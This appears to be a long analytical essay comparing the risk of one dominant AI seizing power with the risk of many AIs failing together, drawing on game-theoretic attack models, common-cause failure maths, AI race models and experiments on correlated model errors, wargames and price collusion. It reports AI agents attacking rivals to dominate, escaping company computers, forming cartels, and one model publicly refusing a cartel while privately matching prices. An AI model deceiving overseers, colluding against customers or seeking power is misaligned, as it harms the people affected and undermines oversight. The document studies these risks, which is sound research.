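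A second method gives an exact figure but needs more information. Suppose the three durations are independent and normally distributed, with means of 15 for the lag, 30 for the attack and 3 for the defence, and standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. Then *L* + *D* − *A* has a mean of 15 + 3 − 30 = −12 and a standard deviation of √(9 + 1 + 9) ≈ 4.4. The first AI wins only if this quantity is above zero. Zero is about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the probability of this is about 0.003.

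The same formula gives near certainty that one AI will prevail in the first example and near certainty that it won't in the second. The second result is also sensitive to its inputs. If the mean lag were 30 instead of 15, the probability would rise from 0.3% to about 75%. With the original means, it would be about 20% if the standard deviations for the lag and the attack were 10 instead of 3. The 0.3% figure therefore depends on knowing very precisely how far apart the AIs would be.

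Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally think that the lag between developers and the time needed to mount a defence are both fairly likely to be longer than the time needed to attack. Their argument about defence comes from cybersecurity. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have time to find one. The defender is safe only if both find the same flaw, which has a 1% chance. The balance shifts only when the defender can find and repair nearly all the flaws. More AGI projects would tend to shorten the lag by filling the gaps between competitors, while progress in unpredictable jumps would tend to lengthen it. The length of the current lag is an empirical question.

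### Whether the leader would attack

An AI that could win might still decide against attacking. In a more elaborate version of the model, each AI weighs the value of victory (*V*), of a failed attack (*F*) and of leaving its rival alone (*N*). It attacks if its chance of success is greater than

(*N* − *F*) / (*V* − *F*).

If victory is worth 100 to the AI, leaving the rival alone 60 and failure 50, it attacks whenever its chance of winning is above 20%. If punishment by other AIs lowered the value of failure to −300, it would need a chance above 90%. If failure left the AI no worse off than leaving the rival alone, any chance of winning would be enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that the punishment could be lost trade or direct retaliation, and suspect that influencing what AIs believe and value may be more feasible than changing attack and defence times.

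But as Carlsmith pointed out about easy takeovers, fear of failure hardly restrains an AI that is almost sure to win. On these figures, an AI with a 92% chance of victory would hold back only if it valued failure at less than −400.

Uncertainty about who is ahead may also discourage attacks. For the trailing AI, the lag adds to the attack time, so its attack succeeds only if *A* + *L* is less than *D*. With a lag of 60 days, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, the leader would win and the trailing AI would fail. An AI that thought it equally likely to be either would expect a 50% chance of victory, instead of nearly 100% if it knew it was ahead. It would also have more reason to defend itself, since a rival might already be preparing to strike. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that developers could make attacks less likely by leaving each AI unsure of its position.

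In the example, however, this restraint disappears if an AI expects its rival to attack. The trailing AI would then lose whatever it did, because it could not finish a defence until day 63, long after an attack on day 6. The leading AI would win if it attacked. An AI that did not know whether it was ahead would therefore gain nothing by waiting. Uncertainty makes an AI more cautious only if a defence might be ready in time or if the rival seems unlikely to attack.

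More rivals also make total victory harder, because the attacker has to divide its resources and beat all of them. If it had an independent 92% chance against each, it would beat four rivals about 72% of the time and nineteen about 21%. But the outcomes would probably not be independent. A leader good enough to beat the second-best AI could usually beat the tenth-best too, so having many rivals far behind it adds much less protection than these figures suggest.

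Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that having more projects makes humanity less likely to decide against building power-seeking AGI at all, and makes a dangerous AGI harder to detect and disable. Greater variety among AIs may also make it harder to align them all by the same method.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave bargaining out of their model, arguing that the trailing AI gains nothing by making concessions because the leader could accept them and still attack. They also leave out people, and think that a war between AIs and humanity would need a different kind of model. The probability that one AI defeats its rivals therefore estimates how easily one AI might come to dominate, but does not measure whether the winner would harm anyone.

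### A fault that all five AIs share

If no AI dominates, the danger depends on how many of them go wrong together. Suppose five AIs defend a country's networks, and each has a 10% chance of going wrong in a given period. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five go wrong is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

But failures can be correlated, which engineers call common-cause failure. The β-factor model is the usual way to estimate such failures because the safety standard IEC 61508 considers it, according to Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat of the train manufacturer Alstom and Mälardalen University. In this model, a fraction β of each component's risk comes from a cause that disables every component at once, and the rest is specific to that component.

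If a fifth of each AI's risk comes from a shared cause, β is 0.2. The shared cause then has a probability of 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, and each AI has an 8% chance of going wrong on its own. All five go wrong if the shared cause occurs, or if it does not and all five fail separately:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.08⁵ ≈ 2.0%.

At least one goes wrong unless the shared cause stays away and all five avoid their separate failures:

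1 − 0.98 × 0.92⁵ ≈ 35%.

(Strictly, this gives each AI a 9.8% chance of going wrong instead of 10%, because the two kinds of failure can coincide. Engineers usually ignore the difference.)

The same method covers the cases in between:

| AIs that must go wrong for disaster | Independent failures | A fifth of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 41% | 35% |
| At least two | 8.1% | 7.3% |
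| At least three | 0.86% | 2.4% |
| At least four | 0.046% | 2.0% |
| All five | 0.001% | 2.0% |

A shared cause makes the worst case about 2,000 times as likely, but it slightly lowers the chance that anything goes wrong, because failures that would have happened at different times now happen together. Which row applies depends on how the country works. A catastrophe would require all five AIs to go wrong if one loyal AI could expose the others and restore human control, but one failure may be enough if the hospitals, banks and telephones all stop when the grid does.

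Adding more AIs does little to protect against a shared fault. A sixth AI would cut the chance of total failure from 0.001% to 0.0001% if failures were independent, but with the shared cause it would stay at 2%. *Common Cause Failures* (2005), a set of lecture notes that uses data centres as its example, gives a more extreme case. If ten components each have a 1% chance of failing and fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 10⁻²⁰. A shared cause with a one in 10,000 chance of occurring raises this to about one in 10,000.

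According to the lecture notes, engineers have a moderate chance of anticipating shared causes of failure such as storms and earthquakes, but a very low chance of anticipating a design flaw or bad training that affects every component. Such flaws are also very hard to guard against. For the five AIs, a flood in a shared data centre belongs with the storms and earthquakes, and a flawed training method belongs with the design flaws and bad training. The country could deal with the flood by moving some of its computers, but this would not remove a tendency to deceive that all five AIs had learned.

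A shared cause might affect only some of the AIs. Suppose three of the five developers start from the same base model, and the 2% shared cause affects only those three. The chance that all five AIs go wrong then falls from 2% to about 0.02%. But if three failures are enough for disaster, the chance of disaster is still about 2.6%. A little variety can therefore protect a country that needs only one loyal AI without helping a country that needs three.

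No one has measured β for attempts to seize power, and the rate at which current models make the same mistakes is at best a rough guide to it. The β-factor model also leaves out cases where one AI's failure causes another's. An AI that went wrong might recruit or deceive the rest, turning an independent failure into a shared one.

### Contagion in a larger population

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), of the US Federal Reserve, try to include this kind of spread in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They model a "fleet" of AI agents built on the same foundation model (a large general-purpose model that companies adapt for different tasks). They start from the banking principle that a financial system can absorb one institution's mistake if the others are healthy. This principle fails when every institution relies on the same AI.

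As in the five-AI example, adding agents does not reduce the risk they share. Nagaraj and Lee measure this risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. When agents fail independently, expected shortfall per agent shrinks as the fleet grows, because it becomes very unlikely that most will fail together, but when they share a model it never falls below a certain level.

A fault can also pass from one agent to another through the connections between them, and whether it spreads widely depends on whether each compromised agent compromises more than one other on average. If the average is 0.8, a single failure leads to about five in total (1 / (1 − 0.8)) before it dies out. If the average is 1.2, a single failure may reach a large part of the fleet. Dividing the agents into separate groups, or making them different enough that the same attack does not work on all of them, can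 keep the average below one, but it doesn't remove the floor as long as the common model remains.

Agents can also fail together without a technical connection. They may imitate each other, and Nagaraj and Lee show that this multiplies both average harm and the floor. In a simple version, each agent's chance of a harmful action is 2% plus half the fleet's average. The average then settles at 4%, since 2% + 0.5 × 4% = 4%. If agents defer to one another more in a crisis, their failures become correlated even without a shared fault. A compromised agent may also persuade its neighbours to help it, so cutting the technical links may not stop an outbreak.

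Having more agents can increase the danger from a deliberate attacker. An attacker who finds a flaw in the common model can use it against every agent that runs on it, so each new agent makes the attack more rewarding without making it harder. Each company pays for its own precautions, but much of the benefit goes to others, so all of them spend too little. This argument also fits a misaligned AI looking for allies or victims, although Nagaraj and Lee wrote it with human attackers in mind.

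They conclude that monitoring and after-the-fact detection cannot remove the floor, and that only prevention can, above all by limiting how many institutions depend on one model. This conclusion follows partly from their assumption that review cannot intercept an irreversible action. The assumption fails when an inspector can delay the action, for example by holding up a large bank transfer for an hour. The argument is stronger for actions that take effect at once, such as releasing a pathogen. The paper's numbers are illustrative, so it shows that a floor exists under these conditions but not how high it is.

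### What reverses the ranking

We can now put these results into the earlier formula, in which the probability of catastrophe by a route is the chance of becoming vulnerable multiplied by the chance of catastrophe once vulnerable. The figures here are illustrations, not estimates.

Let *u* again be the probability that one AI gains a decisive strategic advantage. If none does, suppose there is a 90% chance that the world depends on five AIs that could together disempower people. Suppose also that every AI, including a dominant one, has a 10% chance of going wrong. The table uses three values of *u*, and the highest and lowest come from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's two examples, assuming for simplicity that an AI that can defeat its rivals can also defeat humanity.

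| Probability of a dominant AI (*u*) | Single-AI catastrophe | Many-AI, all five must fail, independent | Many-AI, all five must fail, a fifth of risk shared | Many-AI, one failure is enough, a fifth of risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 9.2% | 0.00007% | 0.14% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 2% | 0.0007% | 1.4% | 25% |
| 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.0009% | 1.8% | 32% |

In the top row, the single-AI route is more dangerous in every case because the world rarely comes to depend on several AIs. In the bottom row, it is more dangerous only if a catastrophe requires all five AIs to fail and their failures are independent. In the middle row, the answer depends on how many failures the country can survive.

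When all five must fail, there is a simple test for which route is worse. Let *q* be each AI's chance of going wrong and *v* the chance of depending on several. The single-AI risk is *u* × *q*, and the many-AI risk is very nearly *v* × β × *q*, because five separate failures are so unlikely. The many-AI route is therefore more dangerous if

β > *u* / *v*.

In the middle row, *u* is 20% and *v* is 72%, so the ranking reverses once about 28% of each AI's risk comes from a shared cause. If three failures are enough for disaster, the ranking reverses at about 24%. The probability that each AI goes wrong, *q*, does not affect this test. Better alignment that halved *q* for every AI would halve both risks without changing their order.

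The test assumes that a dominant AI is no more likely to go wrong than any other. Carlsmith's point about easy takeovers is a reason to doubt this. If a dominant AI had a 50% chance of seizing power, the single-AI risk in the middle row would be 10%. If all five AIs had to fail, the many-AI risk would be only 7.2% (72% × 10%), even if they shared every fault. It would exceed 10% only if one failure, or very few, were enough.

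The table does not include erosion, but the β-factor model can represent part of it. When the five developers move their AIs into the same data centres, they raise the share of breakdowns that have a common cause. When the last engineers retire, nobody is left to provide a different kind of backup.

### A race in which the first AI decides everything

In the table, each AI's chance of going wrong is fixed at 10%, but competition between developers could raise it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster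 for everyone.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety level, *s*, by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost is a slightly greater chance of disaster if the team wins, which it does one time in *n*, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The two are equal when

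*s* = μ / (*en*).

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving the enmity would reduce that chance to 20%.

Information makes the race more dangerous in this example. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capabilities and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

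| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut its safety margin. Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster, but it can lower it when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a great deal. If μ, the importance of capability, is 10, the chance of disaster is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

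Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that merging teams would generally help. In the model of attack and defence, extra projects shortened the lag, which helped to prevent a single AI from dominating. Merging projects could make the first AI safer but also more likely to have no rival, so it could either raise or lower the risk of catastrophe from a single dominant AI.

The race model covers little of the many-AI route because it assumes that nothing after the first AI is finished affects the outcome. It also leaves out regulators, accidents along the way and teams' responses to one another during the race. It assumes that all teams have the same level of enmity and that each knows exactly how much safety it is giving up.

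### Countries that accelerate together

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that simultaneously choose between a baseline pace of development and a faster one with less attention to risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI first. It receives a benefit *F*, and the other receives *S*. If they go at the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by *k*, which represents misuse, loss of control or war.

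A country whose rival stays at the baseline gains (0.5 − *x*) × (*F* − *S*) by accelerating, and loses *k*. If *F* is 100, *S* is 20 and *x* is 25%, the gain is 0.25 × 80, or 20. If *k* is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country ends up with 50 when both accelerate but would have had 60 if neither had.

If *k* is 30, a country that accelerates alone gets 50 instead of 60, so neither country has a reason to leave the baseline if the other stays there. But a country that believes the other is accelerating will still accelerate, because it will incur *k* either way and a slower pace would only reduce its chance of being first. The problem is then a lack of trust, which a reliable way to verify the other side's pace could solve.

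Abraham and colleagues also consider a game with many rounds, in which countries get smaller benefits from AI until AGI arrives. Each country can encourage restraint by threatening to accelerate permanently if the other does. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and when the benefits of steady progress are larger. If AGI could arrive next month, the threat is much weaker because there is little time left to carry it out.

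The paper itself lists many of the model's omissions. The model has only two players, who agree about the risks and rewards, and a country that lags behind cannot benefit from copying the leader. The cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. The main limitation for comparing the two routes is that *k* combines a takeover by one AI with every other kind of disaster, so a treaty that lowered one risk and raised another might leave *k* unchanged.

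### Whether a shared disaster restrains anyone

Investors normally have reason to wait before making a large, irreversible investment that could go badly wrong. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this caution disappears in a race to AGI. If a catastrophe would hurt every competitor equally, whoever caused it, the expected harm reduces the value of waiting as much as the value of going ahead, so it doesn't affect the choice. Competitors would therefore race just as hard whether the catastrophe would cause a minor loss or kill everyone.

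In the RAND model, this is right only when a country's own restraint would not prevent the disaster. The shared cost cancels out if its rival is already accelerating, but not if both are at the baseline, because each can then prevent the disaster by staying there.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms whose restraint can make a difference at any time. Each firm continuously chooses how fast to develop its AI, from zero to a maximum speed. Safety research and public institutions advance at a fixed rate below that maximum. There is no risk of disaster until the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of this research and these institutions, and the risk then rises the further ahead it gets. A disaster ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

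Fudenberg and Koh mainly study one type of stable outcome. If the risk is low, the only outcome of this type is that both firms race. If the risk is high, racing is no longer stable and the firms can keep pace with safety. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster progress in safety and greater patience make restraint easier to sustain, but racing can remain stable even if safety advances almost as fast as AI possibly can.

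A low risk to a firm's profits may still be high for everyone else. Suppose that once AI is ahead of safety, the risk of disaster is the same however large the gap. Suppose also that both firms' profits grow by 4% a year when they advance together at full speed, and that safety advances at half that speed. Under the model's formulas, the firms are jointly better off racing unless the risk of disaster exceeds 2% a year. At 1.5% a year, they would race, with about a 14% chance of disaster within ten years. The firms count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about losses to society.

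Restraint also becomes harder if firms can hide what they have built. In an extension of the model, a rival sees a firm's new abilities only when the firm deploys them, so the firm can build a larger lead before the rival responds. An undeployed AI poses no danger in this extension, but in the single-AI route it might pose the greatest danger, since it could try to escape from a company's computers before anyone outside knew it existed.

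The effect of information differs between these models because their competitors have different opportunities to use it. Armstrong and colleagues find that ignorance makes teams safer, but the teams in their model choose once and can't respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh favour openness because the firms in their model can slow down together and react if one speeds up. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the AIs may be better off not knowing who leads. A rule that made companies disclose their internal systems to one another might therefore help the companies keep to a safer pace, but it could also help the leading AI work out which rivals it could defeat.

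## Experiments with groups of AI systems

The formal models had to use invented figures, such as the share of each AI's failures that has a common cause. Experiments can supply some of these figures, at least for current systems. The experiments bear on three premises of the many-AI route: that AIs fail together, that they side with each other, and that AIs which each behave acceptably can still do harm as a group.

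Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, classify failures in groups of AIs by the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, the agents have the same goal but act in incompatible ways. In conflict, their goals partly differ, and they reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. In collusion, the agents cooperate when people do not want them to.

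Suppose a storm blacks out the five-AI country. The AIs miscoordinate if the grid's AI waits for the telephone network before restarting the power stations, while the carriers' AI waits for power. They are in conflict if the hospitals' AI and the banks' AI each seize fuel meant for the other, and both run short. They collude if the government's AI then hides the banks' share of the blame in return for a favour from the banks' AI.

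Several AIs can also fail at the same time without interacting. This premise is the easiest to measure, because researchers only have to give many models the same questions.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. All 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. On one of these, they all chose the same wrong answer out of nine, and on six others, 36 of the models did.

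Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On the other, with 349 models, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random guessing. Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for developer and design.

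In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in 130 models. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. The researchers compared each model only with models of similar ability from other developers, and corrected for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Harder questions explained little of the increase in overlap. If the trend continues, AIs will become less independent of one another as they become more capable.

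Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues compared models two at a time, but a country that needs one sound AI out of five has to know how often all five fail together, which pairwise comparisons can't show. Suppose models A and B are each wrong half the time, independently of each other. If model C is wrong exactly when A and B are both right or both wrong, all three fail together a quarter of the time. If C is wrong exactly when one of A and B is wrong and the other is right, all three never fail together. In both cases, the errors of any two models are independent.

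Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, therefore counted the questions that every model got wrong. The study covered 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted shared failures on only 2.3%. Chen attributes the excess to something that affects every model at once, which is what the β-factor model assumes. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%.

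Comparing the mistakes that every model makes with those of the best model gives a rough proxy for β, the shared fraction of an AI's risk. Chen tested a smaller group of 15 models on two sets of questions, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested another 15 models on a third set.

| Questions | Best model wrong | All 15 models wrong | Share of the best model's mistakes that all 15 made |
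|---|---|---|---|
| General mix (Chen) | 7.7% | 3.3% | 43% |
| Harder academic questions (Chen) | 15.0% | 3.0% | 20% |
| Colombian law | 9.5% | 1.6% | 17% |

In the earlier example with a 20% chance of a dominant AI, the many-AI route became more dangerous once β passed about 28%, if all five AIs had to fail. These figures fall on both sides of that threshold. They are uncertain, since Chen's two figures are based on 16 and 6 questions, and β would be lower for weaker models, which make more mistakes of their own. Still, they show that β could realistically be large enough to reverse the ranking for ordinary mistakes.

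### One sound AI among many

The study of Colombian law also shows that having one sound AI may not be enough. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so they tended to outvote those that were right. In the five-AI country, four AIs could similarly outvote a loyal one unless people could tell which one to believe.

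Panels of AI judges have the same weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. In about half of these unanimous errors, the judges reported contradictions that were not there. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* calls the general problem "monoculture collapse" and points out that such a failure looks exactly like successful confirmation to an observer.

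AI systems may have more mistakes in common than people do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, where 1 would mean that their errors rose and fell together perfectly. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, although that range comes from other research that used different questions.

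Using AIs from different developers reduces shared errors less than one might hope. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models, drawn from 15 models in five families, judge whether statements were true. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But both models accepted the same false statement almost as often in different-family pairs (8.9% of the time) as in same-family pairs (9.8%). With another method, different-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

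In an invented example, two models each accept 20% of false statements and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, so both accept the same false statement 9.8% of the time (0.2² + 0.36 × 0.2 × 0.8). Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but halving each model's error rate reduces it to 4.2%. A more accurate second AI can therefore reduce shared errors more than a less similar one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested 15 small models on estimating quantities, found no clear difference between families.

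Deliberately varying the method has had some success in reducing shared errors. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models turn descriptions of programs into precise specifications, either twice in one formal language or once in each of two. Among pairs in which both specifications were wrong, using two languages reduced the share that were wrong in the same way from 25% to 22% on one set of tasks and from 10% to 6% on another.

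Goel and colleagues found that differences between models also help when one teaches another. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, stronger students trained on weaker teachers' answers improved from 75.1% to 82.5% on average, exceeding the teachers' 79.2%. Students gained most where their mistakes differed most from their teachers'.

In the same study, all nine AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for the models' accuracy, which is a reason to worry about using AIs to check other AIs. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a more capable Llama model right 67%, although the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, so people may come to depend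 more on such judges.

All of this evidence supports the premise that AIs fail together. But the failures are mistakes about law, mathematics or the future, and these are only a rough guide to whether AIs would seek power together. Two models that learned the same false belief from the same texts may still behave quite differently because of how their developers trained them.

Shared judgements can do harm even when each looks reasonable. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated a labour market in which each employer interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a model picked at random from the 20, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. This is relevant to the premise that acceptable AIs can do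 harm as a group, because no employer did anything unusual. But some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, and careful human recruiters would have rejected them too. Real applicants can also try other kinds of work.

### Agents that want the same thing

Of the three failures, miscoordination is the one that happens even though every agent is trying to help. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated it with two copies of GPT-3.5 acting as drivers. They trained one on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian conventions, under which they pull over to the left. Either rule works if both drivers follow it, but mixing the two can block the ambulance. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes before this training and in 31 of 40 after it.

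The experiment shows that a group can fail even if every member would pass a test alone. It gives little evidence of how often this will happen, because the researchers built the clash into the training and used models that are now very old. Real cars could also exchange signals or learn the local rules. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AIs get better at communicating, except when there is no time to communicate.

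Agents that could talk still failed often in MAST, a larger study by Cemri, Pan and colleagues. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) reports that the study covered more than 1,600 records of AI teams at work, many of them writing software, in seven popular systems. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 87%. The most common fault, 15.7% of those recorded, was repeating a step the team had already completed.

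Only about a third of the faults were classed as problems between agents, such as withholding information or not asking for clarification. The most common of these was an agent acting against its own reasoning, which can also happen when an agent works alone. Without it, the share falls to about 19%. Much of what went wrong in these teams was therefore ordinary incompetence or poor design. That can still be dangerous if the team runs a power grid, but better models may fix much of it.

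Agents' failure to combine the information they share may be harder to fix. *Silo-Bench*, a set of 1,620 experiments that Meiklejohn also describes, gave each agent part of the information needed to solve a problem. The agents passed the right pieces to one another but failed to combine them into the right answer. Adding agents made the group more work to coordinate and didn't fix this failure. In a national blackout, five AIs might likewise report everything they knew and still not realize that each was waiting for another.

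### Shared resources and simulated wars

Experiments on conflict give agents a reason to compete. In GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, several AI agents fish the same lake, graze animals on the same pasture or pollute the same environment. Each gains by taking more, but the resource collapses if they take too much in total. Hammond and colleagues report that even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. They compare this with earlier work in which one agent's greed led others to take more.

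Such a game can end in collapse without any agent wanting it, which makes it a small version of Critch's production web. But the game leaves out most of what protects real fisheries, such as inspectors who impose quotas and courts that hear complaints. Critch and Christiano disagreed about whether people could add such protections quickly enough in an economy run by AIs, and the game does not test this.

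In another 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues put AI agents in charge of eight fictional countries. All five models they tested escalated conflicts in some form, although peaceful options were available. Arms races developed even when the simulation began with no quarrel between the countries. According to Hammond and colleagues, other studies found that models often responded more aggressively than people in military simulations.

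These wargames support Sotala's fear that rivalry between AIs would hurt people instead of protecting them. They are also some evidence against the idea that AIs naturally side with each other, since the agents armed against one another when they could have formed a bloc. But an agent in a text-based war has nothing to lose, no frightened voters and no officers who might refuse an order. Rivera and colleagues also used older models, and newer ones may behave quite differently.

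### Prices that rise without an agreement

Researchers have studied collusion mostly in markets, where it is easy to measure. In the standard game, two firms sell similar products and repeatedly choose their prices. Each firm can win customers by undercutting the other, which should push prices down, but both earn more if neither undercuts. Fish and colleagues had AI agents based on GPT-4 set the prices.

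*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes how LLM pricing agents quickly and consistently settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude, retaliate or avoid competing. Small differences in their instructions had large effects. Agents whose instructions stressed long-run profit sometimes charged more than a monopolist would. Reminding agents that lower prices increase sales led to lower prices, though still above the competitive level. The result held when Fish and colleagues used newer models, mixed different kinds of agents or made demand less predictable.

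High prices alone do not show that the agents have formed anything like a cartel, in which each member expects the others to punish it for undercutting. Agents might also charge too much because they are slow to compete. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) repeated the game with other models and examined the plans the agents wrote for themselves. For GPT-5.2, 9 of 16 final plans included a rule to match a rival's lower price, compared with 3 of 12 for a short-sighted version of the same model and 2 of 32 for gpt-oss-120b, a smaller OpenAI model. Price matching discourages undercutting because a firm gains few customers from a price cut that its rival copies. GPT-5.2 may therefore have had a simple way to keep prices up, which the smaller model mostly lacked.

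Agents can also learn to collude more reliably. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), a process that repeatedly revised the agents' instructions to raise profits led to more stable high prices, which the agents maintained in new simulated markets with different customers. A company might run this kind of process on its own pricing software without thinking about collusion.

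More sellers and more variety seem to weaken the effect, as Drexler predicted. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports prices 36% above the competitive level with three similar agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one still left prices 21% above the competitive level, while pairing a patient agent with a short-sighted one left them 10% above it. When an LLM agent faced a simpler type of learning program, lasting collusion did not develop.

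*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, describes a simulated auction in which sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. Oversight by a regulator reduced the collusion, and pressure from an authority figure increased it. In another simulation, AI firms that chose how much to produce divided the markets among themselves.

These results strongly support the premise that individually acceptable AIs can do harm as a group, because each agent did the job its owner gave it, at customers' expense. They give weaker support to the premise that AIs side with each other against people, because the agents sided with other sellers against buyers, as human shopkeepers sometimes do, and the profits went to their owners. To test this second premise, researchers would have to offer an AI similar deals from a human and from another AI and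 see which it chose.

The markets are also much simpler than real ones, which have new competitors, changing products and laws against price-fixing. According to the survey, few studies have observed AI agents trading together in a live market.

### Cartels that break down

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, created a more elaborate test. In its Vending-Bench simulation, an AI receives $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. In the Arena version, several AIs compete at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

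Anthropic's models have behaved differently from one version to the next. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less often than its predecessors, and found no sign of its predecessors' deception and power-seeking.

Some of this behaviour returned in a later model, Claude Fable 5. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it was the only one of three models to start a price-fixing scheme in the Arena, and it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies. NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that in Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, two models equally likely to form cartels would differ by at least this much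 about one time in ten.

NeuronFeed also describes a case in which Fable 5 publicly refused to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. This resembles the coordination without an exchange of promises that Carlsmith describes. A regulator who read only the agent's messages would have seen a firm refusal.

The variation between versions gives some reason to doubt the premise that AIs fail together. If two models from one developer can differ this much in how they treat rivals, models from different developers may not share the same bad conduct, even if they make similar mistakes in mathematics. The variation also suggests that training can make such conduct better or worse.

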